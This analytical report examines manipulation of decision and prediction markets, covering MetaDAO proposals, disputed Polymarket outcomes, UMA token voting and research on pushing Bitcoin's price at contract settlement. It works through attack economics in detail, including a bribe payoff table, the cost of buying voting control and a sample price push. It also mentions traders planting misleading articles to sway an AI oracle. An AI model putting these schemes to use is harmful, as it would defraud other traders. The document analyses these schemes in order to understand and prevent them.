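MetaDAO, the best-known test of futarchy, launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023 and now also runs decision markets for other projects. Decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs by October 2026, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*.

MetaDAO faced an early attempt to buy a decision, which its founder recounts in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*. A trader named Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's token, META, from the treasury at below the market price, and put about $250,000 into the markets to get the proposal through. He bid up to twice the current price for pass-tokens. Other traders sold to him, expecting to buy back more cheaply if the proposal passed, and the proposal failed. This is good evidence that traders respond to an obvious overbid, but weaker evidence that the consultant's attack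 would fail, because Hawkins stood to gain only a discount on $50,000 and offered sellers a premium of up to 100%, whereas the consultant offers 4%. His purchases of pass-tokens were also cancelled when the proposal failed.

In a larger case in October 2025, MetaDAO's team proposed to create about 1.47 million new tokens and sell them for $6 million to two venture capital firms, DBA and Variant. The discount of roughly 30% would have given the firms a paper gain of about $2.6 million. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that traders exchanged over $878,800 in the decision markets and the proposal failed, after which META rose by more than 16%. DBA's co-founder later conceded that the discount had been too large. Traders blocked a deal that the team and two well-funded buyers wanted, although there is no sign that the buyers tried to push the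 price.

In March 2026, holders of Ranger Finance's token used a decision market to close the trading platform's treasury and share out more than $5 million. Ranger had raised $8 million through MetaDAO two months earlier, and the holders accused its founders of misstating the company's results before the sale. According to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit*, Ranger later shut down without fully paying its staff and suppliers, and a co-founder named the liquidation as one cause. If the accusation was true, futarchy gave investors a quick remedy that courts rarely provide. But a token's price measures what holders receive and leaves out what the company owes to everyone else. SolanaFloor also reported that the founders would not trade on an earlier proposal by holders to spend $2 million buying back tokens. This avoided a conflict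 of interest but kept the best-informed people out of the market, contrary to Hanson's advice.

The case closest to the consultant's is a buyout in June 2026. A group holding about 65% of the circulating tokens of a project called ZKFG proposed to let all holders redeem their tokens for $0.15 each and to transfer the project's intellectual property to a related company. Two earlier attempts had failed. This one passed after three days and $647,450 of trading. Solana Compass reports closing prices of $0.1614 for pass-tokens and $0.1545 for fail-tokens. The $0.15 buyout price was therefore below the token's estimated value without a buyout, and anyone who bought a pass-token at the close and redeemed it lost 7%.

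Traders may have expected the buyout to collapse, since it depended on the group depositing the money within a week. Someone with an interest in the deal could also have produced these prices by buying pass-tokens to get it through, which would have been cheap. According to the proposal, at most 3.9 million tokens were redeemable, so other holders had fewer than 1.4 million to sell. Buying all of them at the closing price would have cost about $16,000 more than their redemption value. Solana Compass does not identify the buyers.

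## How Polymarket decides what happened: a heated thermometer and a token vote

The program that runs a DAO's decision markets can directly read the prices it compares. But most contracts on Polymarket, one of the two sites where users bet on the Coinbase call, depend on events that no program can observe, so a person has to find out what happened and report it. If traders dispute the report, other people have to judge who is right.

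### From the event to the payout

A Polymarket contract has written rules that define the event and often name a source, such as a particular weather station. After the event or the deadline, someone proposes an answer to UMA, the data oracle whose token holders settle disputes. According to Polymarket's documentation, the proposer posts a bond, typically $750, and anyone can dispute the answer within two hours. If nobody does, the contract pays out, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond.

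The first dispute only starts a new round of proposals. NexusFi, a website for traders, explains that this stops frivolous objections from causing long delays, because the same answer can go through at the second attempt. If someone also disputes the second proposal, UMA's token holders vote, with each vote weighted by the number of tokens the holder has staked (locked up as a deposit). Voting takes two to four days. Holders submit their votes in a scrambled form that nobody else can read, and reveal them only after everyone has submitted. Those who voted with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose part of their deposit.

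Traders dispute only about 1.5% of proposals, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. For the rest, accuracy depends on someone checking the answer within two hours. A proposer who would earn $10,000 from a false answer profits on average from risking a $750 bond if the chance that nobody objects is more than 7%.

In August 2025, UMA began accepting proposed answers from only 37 approved addresses, according to Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025). The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* says the addresses belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. Critics saw this as a step towards central control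 and thought clearer contract rules would do more to prevent disputes. Polymarket's documentation still says that anyone can propose an answer.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

On April 15, 2026, a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris recorded a sudden rise in temperature. Polymarket was using the sensor to settle bets on the day's high, and an account called xX25Xx made a $21,398 profit on a $119 bet. The account paid just over half a cent for each $1 contract, a price that implied about a 1 in 180 chance of winning. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a bet that the temperature would pass 64°F (about 18°C), while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* describes a bet on a high of 22°C.

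There is good evidence that something other than the weather heated the sensor. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the rise, and local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Météo-France, the national weather service, told NPR that the airport police had received a complaint about possible tampering with its equipment.

The evidence against the bettor is weaker. The bet was 20 times the account's usual size, and the owner deleted the account after the meteorologists spoke out. A guilty person might do both, but so might a lucky gambler who did not want the attention. The bet won because of a reading that no other station shared, which is suspicious, but a person who heated the sensor could have bet from a different account.

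The popular story that someone used a hairdryer or a lighter comes from weather watchers and Polymarket users on forums, some of whom were joking. When NPR reported on the case in April, the police were still investigating, and the bettor was known only by a username. In May, the security technologist Schneier (2026) wrote in *Hacking Polymarket* that gamblers were using hairdryers on weather sensors, stating as fact what was still a suspicion.

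If someone did tamper with the thermometer, this is a clear case of record manipulation. A battery-powered hairdryer costs little compared with $21,398, so the main deterrent is the risk of getting caught.

Polymarket now settles these bets using a sensor at Paris–Le Bourget Airport. This helps if the first sensor was unusually easy to reach, but a single thermometer still decides the result. A contract could instead use the median of three stations. Someone who heated one of them could then raise the result no higher than the warmer of the other two readings. But the median may not be the temperature anywhere traders care about, and all three stations have to be working. Polymarket could also wait for the weather service to check its data, but traders would get their money later.

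People rigged weather bets long before blockchains existed. A Philadelphia Inquirer article by the historian Jamie Pietruska quotes an 1871 newspaper report of speculators in India who blocked pipes to win bets on rainfall. In US cities in the 1920s, gamblers offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed. In St. Louis, some gamblers altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers, so the Weather Bureau asked editors to reject any report with erasures. A better thermometer would not have prevented the bribery or the altered reports.

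### Pressure on a reporter

Many contracts use news reports to establish what happened, which gives traders a reason to pressure reporters. Schneier mentions that Polymarket gamblers threatened a journalist whose story was used to verify an event. Sending a threat takes almost no effort, and the journalist gets no share of the market's profits to compensate for the risk.

A contract that relies on a consensus of credible reporting is harder to influence in this way, because a trader would have to intimidate several newsrooms. But people can disagree about which reports are credible and how many make a consensus, so a vote is more likely to decide the contract.

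### Why token holders vote with the majority

UMA pays voters for agreeing with each other. It can't pay them for telling the truth, because if it had the true answer to check their votes against, it would not need a vote. Suppose a voter gains $100 if she sides with the majority and loses $100 if she doesn't. She does best by voting for whichever answer she expects the others to choose, whether or not it is true. Everyone voting for the truth is therefore an equilibrium, but so is everyone voting for the same falsehood.

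*SoK* (2025), a review of prediction markets that run on blockchains, compares the token vote to the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which judges try to pick the face that the other judges will pick. The vote often works because the truth is a Schelling point, the obvious answer for people to choose when they can't confer. This argument is strong when the question is who won a football match, but much weaker when honest people disagree about what the contract's words mean. Voters may then try to guess what the largest token holders will do.

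*SoK* warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early. Scrambling the votes makes copying harder, but a large holder can still announce how he will vote. Because voters have a reason to follow one another, even a nearly unanimous result is weak evidence that the answer was clear.

A bet on the contract gives the voter a further reason to lie. Suppose she is 95% sure that the true answer will win. She expects to gain $90 by voting for it and lose $90 by voting for the false one, a difference of $180. Suppose she also holds contracts that pay $20,000 if the false answer wins. She can then expect to make more money by voting for the false answer if her vote raises its chance of winning by more than 0.9 percentage points. A voter with few tokens can't raise it that much, but one with 5% of the votes might in a close contest. If the other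 voters know that several large token holders have made the same bet, they may expect the false answer to win and vote for it even if they have no bets themselves.

### The cost of a controlling share

UMA's security depends on a controlling share of the votes costing more than an attacker could make by using it. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* notes that in mid-2025 all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million, while a single market had attracted $242 million in trading. The trading figure overstates what an attacker could win, because it counts a contract again every time it changes hands, and an attacker can win only on the contracts he holds at the end.

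The Defiant also reports that the ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, or 30% of the average vote, which implies that an average vote involved about 22 million tokens. Suppose that an attacker buys tokens at $1 each from people who never vote. He would need to spend about $22 million to match the existing voters, and about $41 million to hold 65% of the total vote, which *SoK* describes as enough to pass a decision.

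He can sell the tokens afterwards, so his net cost is the fall in their price. If the attack lowers the price by 30%, he loses about $12 million on 41 million tokens. If contracts on the false answer cost 5 cents, each one earns him 95 cents, so he needs about 13 million contracts to break even. Few markets have that many for sale at that price, and buying 41 million tokens would drive up their price too. However, he can vote with the same tokens in every dispute open at the time, and he can also bet on other platforms.

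The calculation is different for someone who already owns a large share. *SoK* found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and 13 controlled more than 65%. Their owners don't have to buy anything, so they risk only the value of their tokens and the penalty for losing a vote. *SoK* adds that if successful attacks lower the token's price, later attacks become cheaper, which could start a spiral.

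### A bribe that costs nothing if it succeeds

An attacker may not need any tokens. In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a bribe that exploits the reward for agreeing with the majority. In the example with rewards and penalties of $100, the attacker promises to pay $210 to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if that answer loses.

| How she votes | Her result if the true answer wins | Her result if the false answer wins |
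|---|---|---|
| For the true answer | gains $100 | loses $100 |
| For the false answer, without the bribe | loses $100 | gains $100 |
| For the false answer, with the bribe | gains $110 | gains $100 |

Given the bribe, a voter whose own vote won't decide the result does better by voting for the false answer, whatever the others do. If all the voters reason this way, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. To make his promise credible, he can lock the money in a blockchain program that pays out automatically. He owes the most if the false answer falls just short of a majority. With 1,000 equal voters, he would then owe money to 499 of them, so he would have to lock up nearly $105,000 for a few days.

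The attack works best on many small voters, each of whom can ignore the effect of their own vote on the result. A holder with a tenth of all tokens has more reason to refuse, because a plainly false result could reduce the value of those tokens. Concentrated ownership therefore makes the bribe less effective, but a few holders can then more easily decide a vote by themselves. None of the reports on the disputes below alleges such a bribe.

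### Voters with money on the answer

The more common problem is that voters have bets of their own. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain data, which found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

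Barron's (2026) found a much higher rate of conflicts. In a random sample of 50 votes over four months, 36 (72%) included voters with active bets on the contract, and in every case they voted the way they had bet. The difference between 72% and roughly 20% is too large to be due to chance, so the two newspapers must have looked at different periods or counted stakes differently.

Barron's finding about how people voted is weaker evidence of corruption than it sounds, because an honest person who thinks the answer is Yes will both bet on Yes and vote for Yes. It would be better evidence if voters with bets often backed answers that voters without bets rejected, or if they changed their view of the rules after changing their bets. Still, nobody in those 36 disputes was reported voting against their own financial interest.

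Earlier, DL News had similarly found that prominent members of a trading chat group had won thousands of dollars on disputed contracts and rarely lost. One member denied wrongdoing and said people in the group often disagreed about results. Skilful trading could also explain why the prominent members won so often.

Polymarket told Barron's that voters have a strong disincentive to vote incorrectly, whatever bets they hold, because they have to stake tokens and lose some of them if they do. But UMA penalizes voters in the minority, so the penalty deters a false vote only if the voter expects the truth to win. The penalty also doesn't grow with the size of the voter's bet. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that the potential conflicts weren't large enough to matter. This is a better defence, since a voter with few tokens and a small bet has little influence and little reason to lie, but it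 doesn't cover voters with many tokens and large bets.

One voter, known as Scout, admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding positions in them, and defended the practice by telling the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". The argument is crude but has some force, because people who have money on an obscure question are more likely to have read the rules and the evidence, while someone with no stake may simply follow the largest voters. UMA.rocks, a group that votes with tokens delegated by other holders, removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation.

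### A minerals deal and a suit

In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal before the end of the month. Ukraine and the US reached no agreement in time, but the market resolved to Yes. According to Cryptonewz (2025), one of the five largest UMA stakers, a user called BornTooLate.eth with about 1.3 million tokens, voted for Yes. UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack and said the system had worked as intended. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, as reported in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

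The vote produced a wrong answer, but one holder probably did not decide it alone. If turnout was close to the average that The Defiant's figures imply, the holder's 1.3 million tokens were about 6% of the vote, so others must have voted Yes too, perhaps because they had bet on it, read "agree" loosely, or expected Yes to win. The result could be due to corruption or to a mistaken majority that voters had a financial reason to join.

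The July 2025 dispute over the suit contract was about what counts as a suit. The contract would pay out on Yes if the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared in public in a suit between May 22 and June 30. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) report in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it had no tie or matching set. Traders proposed and disputed both answers, and UMA's voters decided on No. Losing traders complained that a few token holders controlled the vote, and Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated it.

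A corrupt voter and an honest one could have given the same answer here for the same stated reasons. Even an honest vote would have left many traders feeling cheated, because the rules didn't define a suit. Rules that defined the term or named a person to decide would have prevented most of the argument. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a similar dispute among traders over whether Polymarket had launched its US platform by opening it to a small group of testers.

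### A bitcoin sale that Polymarket did not count

In the largest dispute of early June 2026, the facts were clear. Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds a large amount of bitcoin, and a Polymarket contract would pay out on Yes if it sold any by the end of May 31. The rules named blockchain data and information from the company as the main sources. On June 1, Strategy disclosed in a filing to the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31.

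Cross recounts in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* that the price of Yes rose to 81 cents within hours. Polymarket then added a note to the rules stating that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify, and the price fell almost to zero. Traders twice disputed the answer No. In the final vote, token holders with 98.6% of the voting power supported No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

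A deadline for evidence is reasonable, because without one traders could reopen a contract whenever an old document came to light. But the original rule depended on when the sale happened, and traders had bought contracts on that basis. Polymarket's documentation says that a clarification can't change the "fundamental intent of the question", but this one seems to have done so.

Traders suspected that insiders had used the delay to bet against people who trusted the filing. Cross's account establishes the order of events, but not that anyone at Polymarket profited. The voters may have done what they were supposed to do, since they had to apply the rules as amended. Raising the cost of buying tokens would not have helped the losing traders, because the platform itself changed the test.

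Two of the traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket on July 3 in a New York state court. They accuse it of breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The defendants also include its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, and its chief marketing officer, Matthew Modabber. The plaintiffs want the $1 that each Yes contract would have paid, triple damages and an injunction, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026). Polymarket had not responded publicly when The Defiant reported the case. A court would mainly have to interpret the contract, and the plaintiffs could win on that point without proving that any vote was corrupt.

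### A permanent peace with 60 days to run

Two weeks after the Strategy filing, traders were arguing over whether the United States and Iran had made a "permanent peace deal" by June 15. The two governments had announced a memorandum of understanding. It declared an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" but gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, according to CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?*.

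The rules required the agreement to indicate a lasting end to hostilities. According to CTech, they also required an official signing or clear public confirmation by both governments by the deadline. Critics said the formal signing happened only on June 17. Supporters of Yes cited Trump's statement that the deal was complete and a confirmation from Iran's Supreme National Security Council, both reported in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). During the vote, Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, the US would go back to dropping bombs. By then, more than 99% of the voting power cast had backed Yes, and Yes won.

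Omer Agniyahu, who lost about $2,300 on the contract, calculated that seven holders had 50.3% of the voting power and that all of them voted for Yes. He concluded that these seven had in effect decided a dispute worth about a quarter of a billion dollars. But if the final share for Yes was close to 99%, Yes would still have won about 98% of the vote without them, though the other holders may have voted for Yes because they expected the seven to do so. Since the memorandum supported both readings, this vote is weaker evidence of corruption than the one on Ukraine's minerals.

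According to Cross, Bloomberg found that nine wallets accounted for about half of all the tokens used to vote on Polymarket results over three years, and that these wallets had essentially always voted together and won. Wallets with half the votes will almost always win if they vote together, so their record doesn't show whether they were right, but it does give other voters a good reason to copy them.

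### Checking the votes against AI models

As an outside check on UMA's votes, Wen and colleagues had five AI language models settle 259 Polymarket disputes that had already reached a final result. The models used the official rules and a web search limited to information from before UMA's decision. The researchers ran each model three times on each dispute and used the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's decision most often, in 232 cases (89.6%). The lowest rate among the five models was 71.4%.

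This suggests that an outsider can work out the answer to most disputes from public information, which would be surprising if corrupt votes decided most of them. The result doesn't measure how often UMA is right, because a model that matched a wrong decision still scored a point. Some of the web pages may also have contained traders' predictions about how the vote would go. In the 27 cases where DeepSeek V3.1 disagreed with UMA, either could have been wrong.

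The models did badly at a second task, predicting from the rules alone which contracts would be disputed. The best was 57% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports, and that the clarity of the wording is not decisive. That may be too strong, because better wording might still prevent disputes that the models failed to foresee. The rule about the suit, for example, looked clear until Zelensky put on a dark jacket. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might find more of the gaps in the rules.

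### What could replace the token vote

Coplan has called the present process "messy" and said that improvements are coming. Polymarket had been working on a replacement with Risk Labs and Eigen Labs, another blockchain company, but Eigen Labs told Bloomberg in 2026 that the project was paused. Chepkova reports more than 1,150 disputes in 2026 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025, although Polymarket's trading was also growing. *Whether Is Not When* (October 2026), a study of Polymarket's prices, still described UMA's token holders as deciding disputes.

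Polymarket also plans to issue its own token, POLY, which might replace UMA in settling disputes. The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token* gives no launch date. If POLY were worth much more than UMA, a controlling share would cost more to buy. But Polymarket's traders would be among the people most likely to own POLY, so the conflicts of interest would probably remain.

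Banning people with bets from voting would address the conflict directly, but the ban would be hard to enforce because a token holder can bet from a wallet that nobody can connect to the one they vote with. If the ban worked, it might exclude many of the most active voters and leave decisions to people who know less about the question, as Scout predicted.

Polymarket could also decide disputes itself. Its rival Kalshi does this as an exchange registered with the CFTC, so traders know whom to hold responsible and can complain to a regulator. Chepkova explains that Polymarket had a reason to avoid this, because handing disputes to outsiders strengthened its argument that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the CFTC's authority. A platform that judges its own contracts can also make bad decisions, and Polymarket's own staff made the late change to the Strategy rules.

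*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes adding language models as a middle stage, so that human voters handle only the cases that remain ambiguous. A model has no bets, and people can read its interpretation of the rules before anyone votes. But traders would have a reason to plant misleading articles for the model to find, and the model would have settled the Paris contract on the same thermometer reading.

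## Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract

Some Polymarket contracts don't need a vote. For a bet on an asset's price, a program can compare two prices and pay the winners, so traders can't change the result by threatening a journalist or arguing about what counts as a suit. But they can move the asset's price by trading it.

Since February 12, 2026, Polymarket has run a new Bitcoin contract every five minutes. An "Up" contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes is at least as high as at the start, and a "Down" contract pays $1 if it is lower. The start and end prices come from Chainlink, a data oracle. Several firms each calculate an average price across many exchanges, giving larger trades more weight, and Chainlink takes the middle value. Until August 2026, Polymarket used the price at a single instant for each.

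Combining prices from several exchanges guards against a false price from one of them, but not against real trades, because traders who profit from price gaps quickly carry a rise on one Bitcoin exchange to the rest. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, compared Chainlink's price with the one on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The two prices ended on the same side of the starting price in about 85% of five-minute contracts, and in practically all of them when Bitcoin had moved by more than 0.13%.

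### Two trades

Suppose a manipulator buys 9,000 Up contracts at 50 cents each. With ten seconds left, Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price, so she is about to lose $4,500. She buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin on Binance, which lifts the price above the starting level, and sells it after the contract settles. If she sells for 0.02% less than she paid, she loses $340 plus trading fees on the Bitcoin but gains $4,500 on the contracts. The 9,000 contracts and the $1.7 million are close to the averages that Dai and colleagues found in suspicious cases, but the 0.02% is an illustration. This is outcome manipulation, because Chainlink correctly reports a price at which people really traded.

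Manipulating a settlement price for profit is older than Bitcoin. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Many settle in cash, which means the loser pays the difference between the agreed price and the market price, and nobody delivers the goods. Cash settlement prevents a corner, in which a trader buys up the supply and then demands delivery from people who can't find any. But *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"* (Kumar and Seppi, 1992) showed that a trader with no special knowledge of the asset can still expect to profit by taking a futures position and then trading the asset to move the settlement price. These profits fall to zero as the number of manipulators grows. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2019) adds that this kind of manipulation can leave everyone worse off. Returning to delivery doesn't fully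 solve the problem. *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts* (Pirrong, 2001) shows that one can always design a delivery contract that is harder for a large buyer to corner than a given cash-settled one, but that large sellers can then manipulate it more easily.

A five-minute contract rewards a small push far more than a future does. If Bitcoin rises by 0.03%, a future on $9,000 of Bitcoin gains $2.70. If the same rise takes Bitcoin across its starting price, 9,000 Up contracts go from worthless to $9,000.

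Although the Bitcoin market is much larger than the market for the contract, a manipulator only has to move Bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes. In a typical five minutes, people trade about 105,000 of the $1 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Ten seconds of that Binance trading comes to about $105,000.

### Why the manipulator holds back and ordinary buyers pay

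Dai and colleagues model one purchase of a contract followed by two Bitcoin orders, the second just before settlement. In their numerical example, the true value of a unit of Bitcoin is equally likely to be $1 above or $1 below the starting price. Each ordinary order has a 30% chance of coming from someone who knows which. A market maker, a dealer who will trade with anyone, sets the price by inferring Bitcoin's value from each order.

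If the early order is a sale, the price falls to 30 cents below the starting price. A purchase just before settlement is equally strong evidence in the other direction, so it normally brings the price back to the starting price, where an Up contract has an even chance of paying. Suppose that 4% of contract buyers are manipulators. They would make that late purchase whatever Bitcoin was worth, so the market maker treats it as weaker evidence, and the price stops 2.6 cents short of the starting price. Because the model adds random noise to the settlement price, the Up contract still pays 37% of the time, down from 50%.

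The manipulator therefore earns less per contract the more often she manipulates. The model's formulas give her an expected profit of nearly 10 cents a contract if manipulators are very rare, about 5 cents if they are 4% of buyers, and nothing if they are 8%. Her total profit is highest at about 4%, so she stays out most of the time. Even when she holds a contract, she doesn't push the price if Bitcoin has already moved her way, because that would cost money without changing the outcome.

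An ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that now has a 47% chance of winning overall. She loses on average even if no manipulator is trading that day, because the market maker discounts every late purchase, including the honest ones that would have helped her. In this example, nearly three-quarters of her loss goes to the dealer who sold her the contract, and most of the rest covers what manipulators spend on pushing the price.

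People who buy Bitcoin late in this example pay 2.6 cents less than they otherwise would. By the usual measure, the Bitcoin market has become more liquid, because an order of a given size moves the price less. But the price also responds less to informed buyers, so it carries less information about what Bitcoin is worth.

Hanson's argument that manipulators attract better-informed traders doesn't apply in this model, which fixes how often informed traders arrive. In a real market such traders may well correct the price, but a correction ten seconds later doesn't help someone whose contract has already settled.

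### What happened in the last ten seconds

Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance in three periods. In the first, from July 1 to October 8, 2025, Polymarket had none of these contracts. The second began on October 9, when Polymarket launched a fifteen-minute contract, followed soon after by a four-hour one. In the third, from February 12 to April 8, 2026, it also offered the five-minute contract. For each ten-second interval, the researchers measured net order flow, the dollar value of Bitcoin bought by impatient buyers minus the dollar value sold by impatient sellers.

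After the five-minute contract launched, net order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the five minutes, was about 50% higher than before any of the contracts existed. Price moves in those seconds were 15% larger. About a tenth of each final move then reversed in the next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch and would not be expected if the moves reflected real news.

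Something else in the Bitcoin market could have changed in the same months, so the comparison within the final period is stronger evidence. In about 6% of contracts, Up still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, so a small push could decide the result. The closing jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in these contracts as in the others, and a quarter of the price move reversed. Dealers on Binance offered about 19% more Bitcoin near the current price, as the model predicts. Dealers on Polymarket, who might be selling to the manipulator, cut their offers by 64%.

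The researchers then labelled 1,613 of the 16,073 contracts as manipulated, the tenth with the largest closing burst relative to order flow earlier in the same five minutes. The average burst was $1.7 million, compared with $18,000 in a typical earlier ten seconds. The table shows how often the less favoured side won.

| Price of the favoured side ten seconds before the end | Other side wins, no large burst | Other side wins, large burst in its favour |
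|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

In the last row, people holding the side that seemed almost certain to win lost one time in three. This doesn't prove manipulation by itself, because a large purchase raises the price whatever the reason for it, and late news could cause both the burst and the upset. The bursts also came disproportionately at night and on weekends, when moving the price costs less. That fits manipulation, but the measure divides by earlier trading, so it tends to pick out quiet hours anyway. The reversals and the concentration in undecided contracts are better evidence of manipulation.

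### Who made the money

The blockchain records what every Polymarket wallet won and lost. Dai and colleagues classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the manipulated contracts and made at least $2,000 on them overall.

| Group | Wallets | Result in manipulated contracts | Result in other contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
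| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Retail and other traders | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The retail group lost $4,715 per manipulated contract, compared with $221 per normal one. The manipulators' estimated gain ranges from $4.1 million to $10.0 million, depending on where the two thresholds are set.

The selection rule picks wallets by their profits, so it would find some winners in any tenth of the contracts. The 821 wallets only broke even elsewhere, but this is weak evidence against luck, because lucky wallets would do the same. A later test gives a rough idea of how much profit selection alone can produce. After Polymarket changed its settlement rule, the researchers applied the same selection rule to contracts with unusually large order flow over the whole final minute, where they found little other sign of manipulation. It flagged 184 wallets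 with $1.1 million of profit over 79 days. The market was smaller by then, but the earlier $8.2 million in 56 days is still hard to attribute to luck.

Binance's trading data don't identify traders, and nobody has matched the wallets to Binance accounts. Some of the 821 wallets may belong to people who noticed the late bursts and bet on them without causing any. The profit figures also leave out Polymarket's fees and the cost of moving Bitcoin's price. At the 0.02% loss assumed earlier, the 1,613 bursts would have cost about $550,000, which would reduce the gain but not change the overall conclusion.

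### Were dealers protecting themselves?

The main innocent explanation is hedging. A dealer who has sold many Up contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset the risk by buying Bitcoin. Those purchases could push the price across the line without anyone intending it.

Dai and colleagues reply that once one side is almost certain to win, a contract's value barely responds to Bitcoin's price, so a dealer has almost nothing to hedge. Yet a burst overturned these contracts a third of the time. The timing also doesn't fit hedging. In contracts that ended with an upward burst, dealers sold Up contracts steadily throughout the five minutes, but net purchases of Bitcoin were close to zero until the last minute or so.

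Hedging may explain some of the late buying, but it can't account for most of it, even if dealers chose to hedge everything at the very end. Dealers had sold about 1,350 more Up contracts than they had bought, so together they could lose around $1,400 at most, and covering that doesn't take $1.7 million of Bitcoin.

### Longer contracts

In the model, one remedy is to make the contract last longer. A push can change the result only if Bitcoin is still near its starting price when the contract is about to end, and this becomes less likely the longer people have been trading. In the numerical example, a push can decide the result 50% of the time after one ordinary order, 15% of the time after ten, and about 1% after fifty.

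The fifteen-minute contract provides a test because it settled on the same Chainlink prices. It ends at only every third five-minute mark, so the researchers compared the change in order flow at those marks after its launch with the change at the other marks. The fifteen-minute contract's effect on order flow in the last ten seconds was about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. For the fifteen-minute contract, they found no reversal and no detectable effect on the size of price moves.

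This may overstate the effect of the extra ten minutes. Daily trading in Polymarket's short cryptocurrency contracts grew from a few million dollars in October 2025 to $30–40 million by March 2026, so there was probably less to win during the earlier test. A trader can also still change the outcome of a longer contract by pushing the price if the contract is near even at the end. After February, one push could win both a five-minute and a fifteen-minute contract that ended at the same time. When both were undecided, the closing jump was far larger than when only one was, although the researchers had only 11 such cases.

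### A sixty-second average

An earlier version of the paper by Dai and colleagues proposed only longer contracts. Bloomberg reported on the research on July 15, 2026, and two weeks later Polymarket announced that it would settle on average prices instead. Since August 14, the starting and final prices of the five-minute contract have each been an average over the preceding 60 seconds. (For the week before that, the average covered 30 seconds.)

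Suppose Bitcoin trades at a price P for 50 seconds, and a push then lifts it by $60 for the last ten. The average is

(50 × P + 10 × (P + 60)) / 60 = P + 10

so the settlement price rises by only $10, a sixth of the push. To raise it by the full $60, the manipulator has to lift Bitcoin by $360 for ten seconds or hold it $60 higher for the whole minute. If the price rises in proportion to what she buys, the $360 push costs about 36 times as much as the $60 one, because she buys six times as much Bitcoin and overpays six times as much for each unit. Holding the price up for a minute should be cheaper than that, but it gives other traders time to notice and sell to her.

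Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with the 79 days from August 14.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Order flow in the last ten seconds, compared with 2025 | +30% | +13% |
| Size of price moves in the last ten seconds, compared with 2025 | +7% | no detectable change |
| Almost certain winner loses, large burst against it | 27% | 2.5% |
| Almost certain winner loses, no large burst | 0.7% | 2.0% |

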